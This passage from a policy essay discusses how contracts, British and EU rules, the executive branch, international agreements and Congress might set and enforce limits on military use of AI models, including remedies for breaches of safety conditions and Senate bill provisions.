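If a company's only remedy is to end the contract, it may tolerate small breaches, because termination can hurt troops and provoke retaliation. A contract could instead start with a written explanation within ten days, followed by an audit, notice to the Pentagon's inspector general and the defense committees, and then suspension of one feature or one unit's access. Partial suspension is possible, as Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's defense ministry while continuing to provide others. Suspension is the riskiest of these steps during an operation, and it could conflict with NSPM-11.

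Money is an awkward remedy for breach of a safety condition because contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and a company may lose nothing measurable when an analyst uses its model to watch Americans. The parties could agree on a fixed payment in advance, but courts can refuse to enforce it if it works as a penalty, and taxpayers would pay it. A requirement to notify Congress of breaches might worry officials more than a payment would.

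None of these terms will help much if they apply only to the first contract. When a model reaches the military inside an integrator's product, the integrator has to accept the same duties and pass on the same information. Another section of the Senate committee's bill would require contractors to give the Pentagon an inventory of the AI in their products, including each model's supplier and safety filters. The bill would not require officials to tell developers how they use the models.

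The larger obstacle is suppliers' weak bargaining power. A single supplier that demanded audits could lose the work to a competitor. The Pentagon might still want logs and definitions to help it find errors, but it probably wouldn't accept outside auditors without a law or a joint demand from several leading companies.

### British and European rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's main AI rulebook is JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI from November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, including human responsibility and reliability. It requires the ministry's organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and teams to assess a system's ethical risks throughout its life. JSP 936 covers AI across defense, so unlike Directive 3000.09, it applies to software that only recommends targets.

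JSP 936 is still internal policy, which the ministry applies to itself and can rewrite. A supplier can enforce it only if the contract incorporates it. British policy on weapons calls for "context-appropriate human involvement," which is about as flexible as the American standard. A British commander and supplier could disagree about what those words require, just as the Pentagon and OpenAI could about theirs.

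The European Union's AI Act is binding law with large fines, but it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to member governments, and international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force, according to the Act's preamble. The exclusion depends on the system's use, so the Act can apply if an army lends its image-recognition software to the police.

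The EU AI Act's civilian rules show how specific a requirement for human oversight can be. People who oversee high-risk systems will need to be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias and override its output. When AI identifies someone remotely, for instance from a camera at a railway station, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Act sets no minimum number of people to confirm a target before a military strike.

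### Who should set the limits?

The best reason to let companies set limits is that a developer often learns first how its model fails, and it can refuse to sell for a dangerous use years before a law or treaty exists. But a supplier's refusal can decide a military operation. Elon Musk has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to activate his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Whether or not the refusal was wise, voters had not authorized him to make that decision. Companies also change their policies, as Google and OpenAI did on military work, and a customer can often replace a supplier that keeps its limits.

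The executive branch has more relevant information than anyone else, and its commanders have to answer for failure as well as for excess. It can fit its rules to each weapon and revise them within weeks. But the Pentagon writes and interprets these rules, grants the waivers and investigates itself, mostly in secret. Elections only weakly control decisions that voters never hear about. A president can impose stricter limits, but the next one can remove them just as quickly.

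International agreement is the only option that directly addresses the fear of a less restrained enemy. Governments have sometimes agreed to ban a weapon before it became common, as they did in 1995 with lasers designed to blind people permanently. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Autonomy in ordinary weapons is much harder to verify, because a software update can turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one without changing its appearance. Russia's reported tests in Zaporizhzhia suggest how tempting such weapons are in a war. A country that kept to an agreement while its enemy secretly broke it could lose soldiers and territory.

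Congress has the best claim to set minimum rules. Its members are elected, some can read classified contracts, and a statute applies to every supplier, so no company loses business by insisting on the rules. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called in October for "robust guardrails" in the NDAA. The main objection is that Congress moves slowly and could lock today's assumptions about AI into law. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules expire after one or two years, which would force lawmakers to revisit them. The Senate text is labeled temporary but has no expiry date.

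Section 1647 gives neither companies nor victims a right to sue, and American courts are reluctant to review military operations. The defense committees would therefore do most of the enforcing. They would receive a report on the section every January until 2037 and could withhold money if the Pentagon ignored the section. The same Senate bill already withholds money over smaller matters. For example, it holds back officials' travel funds until overdue reports arrive.
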